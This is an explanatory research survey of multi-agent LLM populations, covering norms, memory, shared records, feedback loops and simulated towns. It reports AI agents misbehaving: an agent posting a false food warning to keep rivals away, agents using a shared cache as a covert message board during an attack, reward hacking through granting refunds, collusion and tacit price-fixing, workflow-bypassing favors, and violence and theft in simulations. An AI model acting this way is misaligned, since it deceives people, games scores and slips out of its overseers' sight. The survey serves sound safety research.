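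These results are compatible with those from the naming game, even though both studies used Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the naming game, an agent uses its memory to predict its partner's choice, and matching that prediction benefits both. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more in any single meeting whatever the partner does, so predicting the partner's move gives no reason to cooperate. The agent uses its memory mainly to decide whom to trust or punish, and each punishment becomes a defection in another agent's record. The studies also measured different things, and a group can settle quickly on universal defection as well as on a letter. In both games, a longer memory prolongs the influence of old events, such as a partner's outdated letter or an accidental defection.

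Memory does not always harm cooperation. In the *CoopEval* games, repeated play with the same partner made agents far more cooperative, which requires them to remember what their partner did. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could also leave a neighbor instead of repairing the relationship. Their revised paper omits earlier experiments with Gemma 3 4B pending validation, so the finding comes from a single model.

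### States that persist without any memory

Agents with no memory of past meetings still formed cooperative clusters that lasted until the end of the runs. The only record of a cluster's history was its agents' positions and current behavior. An agent saw cooperators around it and cooperated, so its neighbors then saw one more cooperator.

The opinion experiments with committed minorities showed the same effect, called hysteresis. Agents without memory kept a new opinion after the agents that had introduced it left. Wiping memory would have changed nothing in either case, because the agents had none. To change such a group, an operator has to change what the agents see one another doing, or how they respond to it.

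### Records that outlive their authors

A shared record is text or another artifact that outlasts one interaction and that several agents can read or change. It can carry a norm to agents that never met those that started it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examines this in a simulated world where no agent lives longer than 100 steps but a run can last up to 3,000. Twenty agents running on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B start on a grid, look for food and can have offspring. Agents can leave written notes, which the study calls artifacts, and choose how long each one lasts. Any agent that reaches a note can read, rewrite or destroy it.

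In one run, an agent left a note at step 2603 ordering everyone to report to a certain location and threatening those who didn't. About a hundred steps later, agents wrote notes calling for independence and declaring such mandates outdated. At step 2790, an agent wrote a new note demanding obedience. None of the agents alive at step 2790 had been alive at step 2603, so the conflict over who should give orders had outlasted the agents that began it. Agents may have passed the conflict on in conversation as well as through notes.

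To isolate the effect of notes, the team ran a version in which agents could write them but not see them. Claude models, which labeled the logs, found the least collective memory and division of labor in this version, but also the most cultural norms per community. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms were short-lived because nobody could look them up, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure how long they lasted. Shared records didn't help the groups survive, since the populations that couldn't see notes lasted the longest, 2,251 steps on average compared with 1,671 in the standard version.

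Giving each agent more of its own history was a poor substitute for shared records. When agents saw their last 20 steps instead of only the current one, populations lasted 755 steps on average and each agent wrote about half as many notes. Each version had only five runs, and their lengths varied widely.

Records can carry norms even if each record is short-lived. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store and a way to send messages, but no memory from one cycle to the next. They prompted the agents to explore and play. Text in the store began to lose letters after about three cycles, and the program deleted it after about 16. Each of the ten runs lasted 100 cycles and used Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and half of the runs also included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

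Jones and Hauert looked for invented names and phrases that appeared in only one run, stayed in use for at least 20 cycles and never disappeared for more than ten. They found many, and some names lasted almost the entire run. Since no text survives much longer than 16 cycles, the agents must have kept copying these terms into new text before the old text disappeared.

A name in a story is closer to a convention than to a norm, and agents faced no penalty for dropping one. Some of the other regularities may not even be conventions. In every run, agents began to label their entries by cycle number, but each agent's prompt included that number, so each might have done this independently. Jones and Hauert did no runs without decay, so they can't say whether the threat of deletion caused the copying.

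### When a private store turns out to be shared

Agents can use a shared record even if nobody tells them it's shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and gave two others unrelated problems. The prompt described a store for intermediate results without mentioning any other agents. Two researchers built separate versions of the experiment. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents with complementary halves got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. This never happened when each agent had its own store.

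Agents found each other's results because the prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. All the agents in the pair looked at the store when they started, but it was still empty then.

Some of the other models rarely wrote down their results. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents in the pair left no results in 100 runs of the original version, but the agents used the partner's result every time the experimenters put it in the store beforehand. A model can therefore use other agents' notes even if it never writes any.

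This has already mattered outside the laboratory. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It found that agents in separate OpenAI test environments had turned a shared software cache into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Shared content can also end up in an agent's private memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could save misinformation from a social feed to their long-term notes and act on it in later sessions. The saved notes can omit where a claim came from, and OpenClaw's trimming of old context didn't reliably prevent the problem. Because OpenClaw keeps long-term notes, at least some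 agents on Moltbook may remember more between sessions than Zerhoudi and colleagues assumed.

### Choosing what lasts

Most of the choices open to a designer involve a trade-off, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter memory window | Groups split less, and old defections drop out sooner | A few unusual encounters can overturn a good norm | Tested: Mehdizadeh and Hilbert; Hishiki and colleagues |
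| A separate store for each agent | Agents can't pass information through it | They can't build on one another's work | Tested: Abrahamsson and colleagues |
| A price for each entry | Agents have a reason to write less | Useful entries cost as much as useless ones | Tested: *TerraLingua* |
| Reasons recorded with breaches | Accidents look less like betrayal | Agents may invent excuses | Only proposed |
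| Limits on who may write or edit | Fewer agents can plant false entries | Errors stay until an authorized agent corrects them | Only proposed |
| Source labels | Readers can discount unreliable writers | Labels take up context, and false ones mislead | Only proposed |
| Expiry dates | Unused entries disappear | So do rules for rare events | Used by Jones and Hauert, but not compared with permanent records |
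| Review before saving | Fewer false or harmful entries | Reviewing takes work, and a reviewer's mistake reaches everyone | Only proposed for norms |
| Reset | Bad histories lose their hold | Good norms go too, and bad ones may return | Only proposed |

In *TerraLingua*, making agents use energy to write each note produced a larger share of highly original notes, but the notes were simpler on average. The study also lists high energy requirements for writing among the conditions that made populations die out quickly. A small requirement might work better in a setting where agents can't starve.

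**Write permissions and source labels.** One *TerraLingua* agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south. In its recorded reasoning, it wrote that it wanted to keep others away and have a clear path. Limiting who may edit existing notes would not have prevented this, because the agent wrote a new one. A source label might have helped later readers if the agent already had a reputation for false notes. The platform should add the label, since an agent could lie about its own identity. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend logging who wrote each entry and giving agents separate namespaces, so that two agents can't accidentally use the same name for different things. In one of their runs, two agents saved different answers as "eighth_term", and the second answer overwrote the first. The first agent noticed the error and submitted its own answer.

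An expiry date removes text that nobody reuses, whether or not it is harmful. A bad norm that agents copy every day will outlast any expiry date, as the invented names did, while a sound rule for a rare emergency may expire before anyone needs it. An operator could make copies inherit the original's date so that copying doesn't extend a rule's life, but this requires a way to recognize copies, which agents tend to reword. For important rules, a scheduled review is safer than automatic deletion.

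**Review.** Reviewers can check an entry most easily when it has a correct answer. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, for example, submitted mathematical proofs to an automatic grader. There is no comparable test for whether a norm deserves to be kept. Before an entry is added to long-term memory, though, a reviewer can at least check whether it came from a trustworthy source and whether it's a fact or an instruction.

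Clearing agents' memories one at a time will probably not reset a stable convention, because each cleared agent's next few partners will fill its record with the same convention again. The operator has to clear all the agents together, along with any shared records that describe the convention. If the agents can see what others are currently doing, the operator has to change that as well.

The old convention may return even after a complete reset. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, large populations that started with empty records and reached agreement settled on the same word every time. A reset can help if the convention arose by chance or from a minority that has since left. If it came from the model's bias or from the payoffs, the operator has to change those too.

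## Feedback: what agents learn from results and from one another

A population can also return to a bad norm after a reset because the results its agents get back teach them the same habit again. Agent populations can have three kinds of feedback loop:

- **Scores in context.** An agent reads its votes, ratings or profits before it acts again. The model itself doesn't change, so an operator can stop the loop by removing the scores from the prompt and the memory.
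- **Training on outcomes.** A developer uses the results to update the model. Clearing the agents' memories doesn't undo this.
- **Peer opinions.** An agent reads what other agents answered and revises its own answer, even if nobody keeps score.

### Scores that agents can see

An agent that sees a score may raise it at the expense of something the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen without any training, and called it in-context reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes its social media posts more toxic to get more engagement.

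Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, caught one such cycle in a simulated customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B:

1. A customer makes an unreasonable request for a refund.
2. The agent grants it, and the customer gives a high rating.
3. The program stores the action and the rating in the agent's memory.
4. When another customer writes, the program puts this record into the prompt.
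5. The agent infers that refunds earn high ratings and grants another one.

The team tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed about the same until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. In the logs, the refund that started the habit appears between rounds 50 and 60.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand in which a harmful shortcut had earned good ratings. Across seven models, agents with this record in memory acted against the user's or the company's interests in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because that kind of answer had worked before. These cases show how agents react to a misleading record, but they don't measure how often such records arise.

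Even when scores are accurate, an agent can learn a sensible lesson from one kind of task and apply it to another where it doesn't hold. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents math problems that they could solve directly or with a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, and using the tool reduced the score by 0.5. The tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or 42 on an easy one. After training to use the tool, a version of Qwen3-4B did so on 57.3% of hard problems. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on only 17.2% of hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

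Scores can also spread a habit through a group. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight Qwen3-8B agents decided in each round whether to collude, then saw what everyone had done and earned. In a typical version, colluders gained 20% if at least four agents colluded and lost 20% otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. With this threshold, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded. Two kinds of training against collusion lowered the rate to 57.1% and 35.7%, but it rose again as the agents played.

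A short calculation suggests why the training's effect didn't last. Colluding is the better choice on average if it succeeds more than half the time. If each agent has a 57.1% chance of colluding, a colluder will find the three or more partners it needs among the other seven about 87% of the time. At 35.7%, this falls to about 48%, which is almost break-even, so a little early success is enough to make collusion attractive. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged collusion instead. The 57.1% and 35.7% figures are rough, because each appears to rest on only 56 decisions (eight agents in seven versions of the game).

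*COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested often adapted their code to incorrect test results. Feedback from another model can also mislead. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when a model repeatedly revises its work to get a better score from another model, the score can keep rising while the quality falls.

However, a visible score doesn't always affect what agents do. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents on Moltbook largely ignored votes and comments when writing their next posts. The agents may have had little feedback to learn from, since 53.9% of posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received no upvotes.

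### Training on what an audience liked

The training experiment by El and Zou, mentioned earlier, covered three simulated markets: product sales, election campaigns and social media posts about the news. One cycle works as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article and writes two messages about it, reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, compare the messages, write down their thoughts and choose one.
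3. The program keeps the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the messages that were kept, and the updated model writes the next ones.

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each of the twenty people wrote. With both methods, they trained the models in a single pass over 1,024 items per market and tested them on 1,024 others. They prompted the models to stay truthful, then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

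These are the results for text feedback:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won against the untrained model | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
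| Social media: contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouragement of harmful behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Rejection fine-tuning brought slightly smaller gains on average and broadly similar harms. Pitches for a watch case show how a harm can arise. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it specified silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

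Nine of the ten pairs of model and harm got worse, but several of the changes are small. The number of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. The number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49, which is almost certainly not due to chance.

Results were more mixed with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and other demographics instead of personas. Models again gained approval, and averaged over both models and methods, populist rhetoric rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18% relative to the untrained models. But election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 6%. So it's fairly safe to say that training on approval can make a model less honest, but which harms appear depends on the model and the audience.

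The gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the extra wins came against an untrained rival and should disappear if every seller trains its agent the same way.

### Societies that train on their own output

In those markets, the approval came from outside the group of agents. Some systems instead produce their own training data. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an isolated society of agents that keeps learning from its own data can't remain safe.

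Part of the argument is that a training round can miss rare safe answers by chance. If a kind of safe answer makes up a share p of the society's output, the probability that a round of N samples contains no example of it is (1 − p)^N. For an answer that appears once in 10,000 outputs and a round of 5,000 samples, this is about 61%. Wang and colleagues assume that behaviors missing from the data tend to fade, which would put rare but important ones at risk, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request.

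The proof doesn't establish that safety must decline, though. Under its central inequality, the agents' information about human safety standards can't increase without outside input, but it can stay the same.

Wang and colleagues also ran two isolated systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions for another, and both trained on the results. The agents became less truthful, and the harmfulness of their answers to jailbreak attacks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other system, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Their resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because they kept repeating one another's errors. The study didn't compare either system with one that received outside input, so it can't show that isolation caused these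 changes.

Other evidence suggests that isolation isn't necessary. Shao and colleagues found that single models became less safe after training on coding tasks they had set themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B got gradually worse over 200 training steps, whereas the customer service agent's behavior changed abruptly. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training on posts by Moltbook's agents made a model less truthful and less aligned, but training on Reddit posts did so about as much. Some of the loss may therefore come from any further training without safety examples.

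### Debates that settle on a bias

Peer opinions can reinforce a bias within a single conversation. In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. For several rounds, a program then shows each agent the others' answers and asks it to update its own.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used this procedure on two realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. The investors favored American stocks, and the judges favored their own model's answers. When the sampling temperature was below 0.5, a modest initial bias became a consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios earned less relative to the world market, and the judges agreed less often with human ratings. The groups were more robust at higher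 temperatures.

Okawa explains this with a threshold that resembles the one in the conformity model described earlier. Let λ be the pull that one other agent's answer exerts, z the number of agents whose answers each agent sees, and T the temperature. A small majority tends to grow from one round to the next if

λz/T > 1.

Suppose ten agents with no bias of their own all see one another and λ is 0.1, so λz = 0.9. At T = 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, and a six-to-four majority grows on average to 67% of the group in the next round, then to 78% and 88%. At T = 1, the ratio is 0.9, and the same majority shrinks on average to 59% and then 58%. A slight shared bias usually decides which side gets the majority that then grows. In groups this small, chance makes the change at the threshold gradual.

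Okawa tested 11 models on simpler choices, such as whether to assign a task to Jane or John. DeepSeek V3 conformed most. The GPT models had a negative λ, meaning they tended to move away from the majority, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano reached near-unanimity at low temperatures. This is probably because at a low temperature every copy gives its favorite answer almost every time, with or without a debate. Some of the effect of temperature is therefore unrelated to peer influence, so an operator should compare a group's final answers with those the same agents gave alone.

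### Groups that run out of different ideas

Even without a shared bias, discussion can narrow the range of ideas a group produces. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. The agents discussed a topic in assigned roles, and an editor turned the discussion into a proposal. The team measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. Human experts comparing pairs of sets agreed with the score 87% of the time.

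Groups of junior researchers with no leader had the highest diversity score, 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. Groups led by a senior expert were also much less diverse than the juniors. Senior agents in a group without a hierarchy produced more diverse ideas than junior ones, so seniority alone didn't explain the lower diversity. The expert groups got a higher quality rating, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the juniors, but DeepSeek-V3 itself gave the ratings.

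Larger groups helped little. The score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3 distinct ideas.

Posts on Moltbook did not narrow in this way. Li and colleagues found that the average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual posts still differed widely. This fits with how little the agents responded to one another. They did respond somewhat, though, since Feng and colleagues found that conflict early in a thread made later conflict more likely.

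### What can weaken a harmful loop

**Scoring audited outcomes.** An operator can reward something closer to the real goal than approval, such as purchases that customers keep, and check a sample of the results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reliable improvement needs evidence of quality independent of the score being optimized. Nobody seems to have tested this on a population of agents. Replacing simulated approval with real people's approval isn't enough, because a buyer who has only read a description can't tell that the silicone it mentions is invented.

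Audits are slow because customers need time to discover problems, and detecting rare harms requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, an auditor would need to check about 500 posts from before training and 500 from after. For Llama's rise in misrepresentation, the auditor would need about 36,000 pitches from before and 36,000 from after. An operator who can't check that many could start with the riskiest claims. The auditor must also be accurate, because agents can learn to exploit an audit's mistakes, just as *COBALT*'s models adapted to faulty tests.

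**Hiding or delaying scores** should weaken the feedback loop that runs through the agent's context, but this hasn't been tested directly. The nearest evidence is that Shao and colleagues' agents never took the harmful shortcut when they had no memory of past ratings. Those agents had no memory of their past actions either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. On a platform like Moltbook, where agents hardly react to votes, hiding them would probably change little. Hiding or delaying scores also makes agents slower to learn from honest successes. A delay is most useful if the operator uses it to audit the results and remove dishonest winners before publishing the ranking. Hiding scores from agents doesn't help if the developer still trains on them.

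A milder option is to tell agents that their memories are for reference only and that they must decide independently. This takes one sentence in the prompt and doesn't slow anything down, but it only reduced the rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4% in Shao and colleagues' handwritten cases.

**Adding outside input to training.** Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, filtering each round's data with an outside verifier, mixing in real-world data, and returning to an earlier version of the model when it drifts too far. Shao and colleagues tried a round of safety training after self-training, which raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Each of these measures takes extra computing or human work, and returning to an earlier version may also discard useful skills.

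**Independent answers before discussion.** Chen and colleagues found that groups whose members wrote down ideas before talking started with the most diverse ideas. Splitting a group into subgroups preserved more disagreement later. In Okawa's debates, agents also answered alone in the first round, but low-temperature groups still settled on a bias. An operator therefore needs to save the first answers and use them, for instance by taking a vote before the discussion starts. This adds a step and leaves disagreements that somebody has to resolve. The approach may also work less well with some models. In one comparison, subgroups made o1-mini's ideas less diverse, although the agents' roles also differed.

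**Mixed models.** When Okawa combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three, the groups reached a weaker biased consensus than three copies of one model. Final positions ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups and from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups, depending on how strongly Okawa pushed the agents toward one option. On this scale, 0 is an even split and 1 or −1 is unanimity. Groups that mixed temperatures were also less biased on the investment and judging tasks, and performed better. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers also weakened consensus.

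Mixing models doesn't replace independent work, however. Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of group structures when they combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A mixture can also give the largest model more influence than the rest, as the naming games showed. The main drawback is that mixed groups agree less. That disagreement is useful when agents judge job candidates or look for new ideas, but not when they only need to settle on the same file format.

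## Separating beneficial norms from brittle and unsafe ones

Disagreement among agents is worth its drawbacks only if it stops them from settling on something bad. To judge a shared habit, an operator has to ask three questions. Is it a norm, or would each agent act that way on its own? Is it robust, or would a small change in the population end it? Is it good for the people and agents it affects? Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Boyd and Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior in a group, whatever its other consequences. A well-enforced norm can therefore last a long time even if it is harmful.

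### Whether it is a norm

The three behavioral tests by Anagnou and Salge, mentioned earlier, are as follows:

1. **Regularity.** Do the agents' actions become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** If the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, does the regularity disappear?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** If the experimenter runs the population again several times under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on something else?

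A norm has to pass all three tests. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but each would go there even if the others didn't, so nothing social maintains the pattern.

High-frequency trading does not meet the criterion of having multiple equilibria. Trading firms compete to react to prices a few milliseconds before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm invests in speed because the others do, so the race is socially maintained. But no firm can punish a rival for being fast, so every market of this design ends up at the highest speed that technology allows.

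An operator can use this distinction to decide what to change. Persuading a few trading firms to slow down would achieve nothing, whereas replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions would remove the reason to race. But if a habit is one of several equilibria, pressure from a committed minority may be enough to change it permanently.

The maintenance test can give surprising results. Bin Tareaf compared public goods games with and without the option to punish. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, agents contributed less in the final round when they could punish, by up to 53% of what they had to spend. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished. Formal punishment did not maintain cooperation among these agents. A complete test would also have to account for informal punishment, since an agent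 in this game can punish the others by contributing less.

A regularity that survives the test may still be a norm if the same community enforced it in the past, as when people have internalized a rule. Emulated regularities, the trained habits described earlier, don't qualify.

### Where a model's stake comes from

Sanctions work only if the agents have a stake in what is threatened. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes by their source. A context-level stake, such as the points in the naming game, comes from the prompt and disappears when that text is removed. An emulated stake comes from training, either the initial training on human text or later training that rewards answers people like, and it persists across prompts.

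Many real instructions fall in between. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has defined a score for either goal. Training largely determines which goal the agent gives up first.

The best evidence that models emulate stakes other agents could act on comes from an experiment by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge describe. Models voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after hearing their peers argue for one side. They agreed with the peers more often when the ballot was named instead of secret, when the vote would count in a performance review, and when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with. Five of the six models conformed in this way. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, language models chose product descriptions written by language models more often than human raters did,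 without being offered a reward for it. If such models make purchasing decisions, sellers will have a reason to have models write their product descriptions.

An operator can remove a context-level stake, but not an emulated one, by editing the prompt. To find out which kind supports a habit, the operator can run the same task with explicit points and with an open instruction such as "what do you recommend?", and compare the results. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which stage of training the stake came from. Anagnou and Salge add that the operator should measure what agents do, because an agent may apologize after a sanction, promise to change and carry on as before.

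### Whether it is robust

A brittle norm is one that a small change in membership, group size, memory or payoffs would overturn. An operator can test for brittleness by letting a population settle, making one such change, and checking some time later whether the norm persists. The changes should be about as large as those likely in deployment, such as replacing a tenth of the agents or halving the memory window.

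The critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a norm measures how well the norm withstands changes in membership. Another test is to have some agents choose at random throughout, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) does to add noise to a social dilemma on a network. Random agents are a useful check because most newcomers to a real population will simply not know the norm, rather than be trying to attack it.

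Starting a new population under the changed conditions tests whether the norm would form, not whether an existing population would keep it. As in the naming game, a population may keep a convention that a new one of the same size would never form.

The list of disturbances should also include changes in how prompts present information. Bin Tareaf tested two kinds of change in five games played by 12 small models. Changes to what the agents were told, such as a new persona or a shorter memory, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes that presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71, but some of those eight effects were large. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points among Qwen3-14B agents and by 40 among Llama 3.1 8B agents.

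Across 9,115 runs, only the finding that naming conventions formed met the study's standard for robustness. Giving agents points for choosing different names didn't reverse this finding, which also suggests that the points weren't sustaining the conventions. A norm needs rewards or penalties from other agents, at least while it is forming, so some change in payoffs should weaken it. A trained habit doesn't depend on those rewards or penalties and will often be more robust than a norm.

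### Whom it harms

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name three ways in which a population of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals reach an outcome that some could improve on without making any of the others worse off. An overfished lake counts as well as a fight.
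- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where other people need them to compete.

A convention that works well within one population can cause miscoordination when two populations meet. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, where cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for two unmodified models.

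A norm can also fix one failure by causing another. For example, when sellers stop undercutting one another, they end a conflict among themselves but start colluding against their customers.

Some harmful norms fit the categories less well. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents did one another favors that bypassed the intended workflow and harmed teams that weren't present. The nearest category is collusion, though nobody had wanted these agents to compete. Among GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, about four in five of these favors followed a request from the other agent. Each agent saw only the test results for its own task, so its feedback didn't show the damage. A practical check for harm is therefore to list everyone the norm affects, then ask which of them have no part in it and no way to object.

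### Three examples

The three questions give different answers for a naming convention, a fishing quota and a tacit price agreement.

| | Naming convention | Fishing quota | Tacit price agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a norm? | In small groups, yes. In large ones, often not, because every run ends on the same name. | Yes, if villagers penalize overfishing and could have settled on another quota | Yes, if sellers punish price cuts and could have settled on another price |
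| Is it robust? | Usually, if the model favors the name | Depends on how the villagers word it | Often with two or three sellers, less so with more |
| Is it good? | Yes, until the group meets one with a different name | Yes, if everyone gets enough to eat | For the sellers only |

The lake limits which quotas can work, but more than one can. Anagnou and Salge give a similar example from farming. In survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, almost all landowners and labourers within a village divided the harvest in the same proportions. But the proportions differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

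A quota can be brittle even if everybody obeys it. In the rich version of the fishing game by Gupta and colleagues, a half-full lake of 150 fish grows by 45 a round, so ten villagers can each take a quota of 4.5 without shrinking the stock. If an eleventh villager arrives and follows the same quota, the catch rises to 49.5 and the stock falls to 145.5 in the first round. The smaller stock regrows more slowly, so it falls by more each round. After ten rounds about 90 fish are left, and in the fifteenth the villagers empty the lake.

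A shared limit of 45 fish for the whole village would still work after the newcomer arrives, but not after a bad season, because the stock grows by fewer than 45 fish when the lake holds less than half of what it can support. A limit set as a fixed percentage of the current stock would work in both cases, but villagers would get less in bad years, and some might not have enough to live on.

The makeup of the population also matters. In Gupta and colleagues' version of the fishing simulation, which used simple rule-following agents, altruistic populations sustained the fish longest when the stock grew slowly. When it grew fast, populations that mixed altruistic and selfish agents usually did best, because selection had more variation to act on. A quota that passes its tests where fish stocks grow fast may therefore need a different mix of agents where they grow slowly.

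The price agreement is the clearest case of a harmful norm that lasts. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge discuss, simple learning algorithms set prices in 1,000 runs with identical settings. Like the GPT-4 sellers described earlier, they kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts, though the prices they settled on varied between runs. The threat of punishment makes such an agreement robust. Among the DeepSeek-R1 sellers, the agreement survived a change of model but weakened once four or more sellers competed.

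Similar agreements may already exist outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. These algorithms were far simpler than language models, and we can't tell from the higher margins alone how the stations sustained them. But customers bear those margins whether or not the pricing habit meets a definition of a norm.

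### Emergence World

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours and had one kind of payoff. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. In four versions, a single model ran all the agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed the four models. All five versions had the same roles, rules, tools and starting conditions.

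The town has more than 40 locations, and many of the 120 or so tools work only in certain places. Agents keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. Their energy falls constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. Any agent can propose a law at the town hall, and it passes if 70% of all agents support it.

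The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the software allowed all three. The prompt also gave agents reasons to break the rules. It listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence is criminal. A theft could bring in up to ten credits. The "conflict mediator" agent's role description recommended "physical confrontations". The worlds therefore tested which of several conflicting instructions each model would follow, as well as how the agents affected one another.

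| World | Agents alive at the end | Violations, as a share of actions | Articles added to the constitution | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 15 | 12 |

The 1.4% figure for the mixed world follows from the rates for its four models. The Grok agents began punching one another and stealing within hours, and all were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but never voted on anything, and also died out. In the Gemini world, violence and arson continued to the end, but nobody died.

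Each row describes one run, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative of its world. They ran every configuration several times and report that the general pattern was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about the models. They used cheap, fast versions of most models, so the results are little evidence of how the companies' best ones would behave.

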